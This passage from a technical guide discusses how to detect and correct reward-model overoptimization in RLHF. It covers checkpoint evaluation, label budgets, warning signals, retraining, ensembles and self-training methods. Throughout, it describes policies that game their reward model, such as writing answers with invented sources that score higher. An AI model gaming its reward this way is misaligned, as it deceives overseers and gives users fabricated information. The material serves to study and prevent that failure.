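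A reward model that fails this test is a poor choice for training, but passing doesn't guarantee success under PPO, as Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward model showed.

The value of $N$ also matters when annotators themselves pick the best of $N$ responses to create training pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive what a reward model learns if the rejected response is an independent sample. When no single response is common, the learned reward is approximately

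$$(N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the policy's responses that are no better than $y$. The learned gap between a median response and one at the 90th percentile is 0.59 for $N=2$ and 8.8 for $N=16$. Wide gaps are easier to learn from few labels. But with $N=16$, the chosen response comes from the worse half only once in 65,536 times, so the data contain few comparisons that link poor responses to mediocre ones. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the bottleneck. Their advice counts picking the best of $N$ as one label, though, and a person has to read 16 responses to provide it when $N=16$.

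### At each checkpoint

Once training is under way, the developer can repeat the following check every few hundred updates:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy, on prompts that training doesn't use, and score them.
2. Sort the pairs into bands by the higher score in each pair. Draw a random sample from every band, with more from the top.
3. Have people or an automatic checker judge the pairs without seeing the scores.
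4. For each band, compute the accuracy and the overstatement, which is the predicted chance that the higher-scored response wins minus the share of pairs in which it did win. For overall figures, weight each band by its share of the policy's pairs.
5. Have the same judges compare other current responses with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts.

Score bands matter because errors concentrate among high-scoring responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a study from Anthropic, found that its reward models' predictions became less reliable as scores rose. The researchers attributed this to a lack of training data in the high-score range.

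Step 5 catches a flaw that all the current responses share. If the policy in the A/B/C example wrote only type C answers, which have invented sources, every pair would be a tie and step 4 would find no errors. Step 5 would expose the problem by comparing these answers with the initial policy's careful ones.

The final reward model in the Anthropic study was 74% accurate on pairs from early models, 70% on pairs from best-of-N selection and 67% on pairs from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Because it had trained on all three kinds, the researchers concluded that better responses are harder to tell apart. A fall of that size is not worrying if people still prefer the current policy to the initial one by as much as the reward model's scores predict. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, separates hard pairs from easy ones by giving accuracy for each strength of preference,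 and treats accuracy on clearly different responses as the most important.

### How many labels does this take?

Suppose accuracy was $p_1$ at the first checkpoint and has since fallen to $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a standard test at the 5% level, each checkpoint needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

labeled pairs.

| Fall in accuracy | Labeled pairs per checkpoint |
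|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | 330 |
| 75% to 70% | 1,250 |
| 75% to 72% | 3,400 |

With 400 pairs per checkpoint, the developer would miss a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% about two times in three. Measuring the starting accuracy once, very precisely, roughly halves the number of pairs needed at each later checkpoint. Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely, and ten tests at the 5% level can have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one. The developer should therefore confirm any fall with a second sample before acting on it.

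If 1,250 pairs fall evenly into five bands, each band's accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points. That is small enough to reveal serious exploitation, but too large to detect a fall of a few points within one band. For example, a score gap of 2 predicts that the higher-scored response has an 88% chance of winning, so an observed rate of 70% in the top band would stand out.

Unreliable labels greatly increase the number of pairs needed. If annotators pick the worse response 20% of the time at random, a true fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% looks like a fall from 65% to 62%, and detecting it takes about 4,000 pairs. Nie and colleagues saw this problem in a study where three annotators judged each pair. When they tested a reward model that scored each response separately against one randomly chosen label per pair, training appeared to raise its accuracy only from 59.0% to at most 60.2%.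 On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Unanimous pairs are easier than average, so these higher accuracies don't apply to all pairs, but they do show that the model improved. Reward models trained on single labels did about as well as those trained on unanimous ones, so repeat labels are more useful for test pairs than for training pairs.

Using mathematics problems with an answer key avoids this expense, so Agnihotri and Kapoor could check every response their policy wrote during training.

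### Signals that need no labels

Training software already records several quantities that might show when a check is due. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns about relying on the training reward and lists several failures in which that reward rises while held-out quality falls. One of these failures occurs when the software formats prompts differently in training and in evaluation. This problem is unrelated to the reward model, so a developer should rule it out before paying for new labels.

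A high KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model is wrong. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained a reward model over several rounds. Beyond about 200 nats, gold rewards turned negative for policies trained against the first reward model but stayed positive for policies trained against later ones at the same divergence. A low effective sample size doesn't prove that there are errors either, because the reward model may still score unfamiliar responses correctly.

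Disagreement between reward models is more informative than agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* split its comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then optimized policies against one model and tracked the scores of the other. The two models agreed early in training but later diverged, with the model not used for optimization giving lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The paper notes that the two models may share errors, so their agreement is weak reassurance.

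Two reward models gave conflicting results for the twelfth version in Nie and colleagues' series. One, trained on users' conversations, scored the new version above the old one 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. The other, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. That threshold is based on a single failure, and engagement measures how much people use a chatbot, not how good its answers are.

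Response length can be an unreliable warning sign. It stayed fairly stable across all 15 versions, including the failed one. Emoji use jumped in the failed version, but it also jumped in the version before, which was one of the most successful. Longer responses can also be better ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) cites results on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing chat models, where PPO more than doubled the average length. Human judges preferred the PPO model's answers to a reference model's 55.1% of the time, compared with 44.3% for the policy before PPO. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run, too, responses grew longer without any sign of overoptimization.

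### Retraining on new labels

Developers have retrained reward models on fresh labels since the first experiments with language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers sampled four responses per prompt and asked people to choose one. In some runs, they kept collecting choices among the current policy's responses and periodically retrained the reward model.

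The 2022 Anthropic study tested whether the source of the compared responses matters or only the number of comparisons. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. Another learned from the same number, split evenly among early models, best-of-N selection and policies trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, the researchers collected labels on several snapshots of the policy at once.

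New labels also have to cover good responses. For safety, the crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained few examples of a good answer to a difficult request. Early policies learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. For Llama 2, Meta collected preferences in weekly batches and built its test sets from the chat model's own outputs.

Wolf and colleagues compared ways of combining labels across repeated rounds of reward model training. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled new responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels, then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample drawn from all rounds. But by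 the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others, so its advantage may come from having more data.

Wolf and colleagues found it safest to restart the policy from the fine-tuned model in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round had often already overoptimized, and they rarely recovered, even with a better reward model. Averaging their parameters with those of an earlier policy helped, but not in the worst cases. Ackermann and colleagues, however, got better results by continuing from the previous policy and moving the KL anchor with it. Continuing may be safe if each round stops before the policy overoptimizes, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping when the policy isn't restarted.

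The gains shrank after three rounds. In every round, the distribution of the reward model's scores drifted away from the gold model's at high divergence, so even the later reward models became unreliable beyond some divergence. All these models were very small, and the KL penalty was weak.

In production, prompts also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model separately on prompts from conversations with the latest version and on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The newer prompts led to 10.6% greater depth of engagement than the older ones.

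### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response. The policy can train on their average, on the lowest score, or on the average minus a penalty for disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles against a gold model. According to Wolf and colleagues, cautious rules such as taking the lowest score showed promise in those tests, while averaging added little.

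These rules lower a response's score only if the models disagree about it. In the A/B/C example, type C scores 1 point more than type A, so the penalty for disagreement must exceed 1 point to reverse their order. Reward models trained on the same dataset may all overrate invented sources by the same amount, in which case there is no penalty. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

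Wolf and colleagues built their ensembles from reward models trained in different rounds, which should make the errors more varied. With 70 million parameters per model, the ensemble average did no better than the newest reward model alone. At 160 million, ensembles came close to a single model trained on the pooled labels, but they need more computation because every member has to score every response.

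### Can a reward model teach itself?

Several recent methods update the reward model on the current policy's responses without any new human labels. Something else then has to supply the information about which responses are better. Take a pair with a score gap of $\Delta$, and let $t$ be 1 if the label favors the first response and 0 otherwise. Training on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the gap in proportion to

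$$t - \sigma(\Delta)$$

If $t$ is a random draw from the reward model's predicted probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, the expected change is zero. If the label favors whichever response scores higher, the gap always widens, even when the order is wrong. In the A/B/C example, the reward model would become more confident that answers with invented sources are better than careful ones. Training a mostly accurate reward model on its own labels may still help, because patterns in the correct labels can outweigh scattered errors. But this training can't be expected to correct an error that the model makes consistently.

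In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the reward model using its own scores, in a method called SAVE. They add a second output that estimates the average score for each prompt. SAVE labels responses that score well above this estimate as good and those well below it as bad, then trains the reward model to separate the two groups' scores further. The reward model's average accuracy on six public benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with another. Continued training on an existing preference dataset gave 76.4%.

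Small changes to the method removed the gain or reduced accuracy. Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest left accuracy at about 76%. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain that this pairing widens the gap even between two equally good responses. Using the average of the sampled scores instead of the learned estimate lowered accuracy to about 69%. All the benchmarks are fixed datasets, so these figures don't measure whether the reward model got better at judging the current policy. In the A/B/C example, the average score under the current policy is 1.55, so SAVE would count type C, with a score of 2, as good and type A, with a score of 1, as bad.

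*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, which also trains the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scored responses, but adds the policy's internal representations of the response as an input. These representations may contain information about quality that the reward model lacks. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% or 78.6%, depending on the policy. With a Llama policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%, even though the policy moved further from the reference policy.

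Without the extra input, updating only the reward model's final layer on its own judgments gave a smaller gain in chat, to 31.0%. On summarization, it lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. Training on its own judgments may not be the only reason for the drop, since a reward model retrained on UltraFeedback's preference labels did almost as badly, at 67.3%. R2M's accuracy was also measured on a fixed test set, so its on-policy accuracy is unknown.

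Lang and colleagues' Reward Learning on Policy creates preference labels from agreement among the policy's own answers. The policy answers each instruction ten times, and a separate model groups the answers by meaning. If at least half fall into one group, the method labels an answer from that group as preferred and one from outside it as rejected. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator agreed with 59% of these labels and 56% of labels based on the reward model's scores. After retraining with the new labels, the policy's win rate with human judges rose from 55.1% to 57.4%, a difference within the sampling error for 805 instructions.

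Majority agreement is most dangerous after a policy has learned to exploit the reward model. In the A/B/C example, the current policy writes type C answers, which contain invented sources, 60% of the time. If the method grouped those answers together, it would usually label one of them as the preferred response. The preferred responses were also longer on average (510 characters, against 449), so retraining on them could strengthen a bias toward length.

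*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that assumes the old preferences carry over to the new responses. DIAL trains the reward model on labeled pairs from one domain, while making its internal representations of unlabeled text from a second domain hard to tell apart from those of the first. It raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring English preferences to Korean, Thai and Chinese. It raised the rank correlation with the true ratings from 0.51 to 0.56 when transferring from short arguments to long student essays, while a model trained on labeled essays reached 0.86.

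Wu and Choudhury bound the error in the new domain by the error in the old one plus a term for the distance between the domains. Such a bound holds only if true preferences change as smoothly as the scores do. Without that condition, Ben-David and colleagues' example of odd and even grid points is a counterexample. Wu and Choudhury also didn't test DIAL on a policy during optimization. If invented sources are the main difference between new and old responses in that setting, making the two indistinguishable could remove the feature that the reward model needs to detect.

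RLAnything, from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, gets information from outside both models. The policy attempts tasks with checkable outcomes, such as operating a computer or writing code. In the computer and game tasks, a reward model judges each step three times, with a verdict $S_j$ of 1 or −1. The quality of the step is

$$R = O + \tfrac{1}{3}(S_1 + S_2 + S_3)$$

where $O$ is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. Each verdict then earns the reward $R \times S_j$. Because the average verdict lies between −1 and 1, the verdicts can cancel the outcome but never outvote it. There is still a gap. The method compares the three verdicts on a step with each other, so when all three are the same, the reward model learns nothing from that step, even if they are wrong.

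On computer tasks, training the reward model this way raised its accuracy on individual steps from 86.0% to 88.7%, and adjusting the difficulty of the tasks raised it to 91.3%. The gains were largest for code, where the reward model writes tests for the policy's programs. On LiveBench, the share of correct tests rose from 27.8% to 73.3%, and to 78.9% with adjusted tasks. Essays and advice have no such outcome to check, so people still have to supply the outside information.
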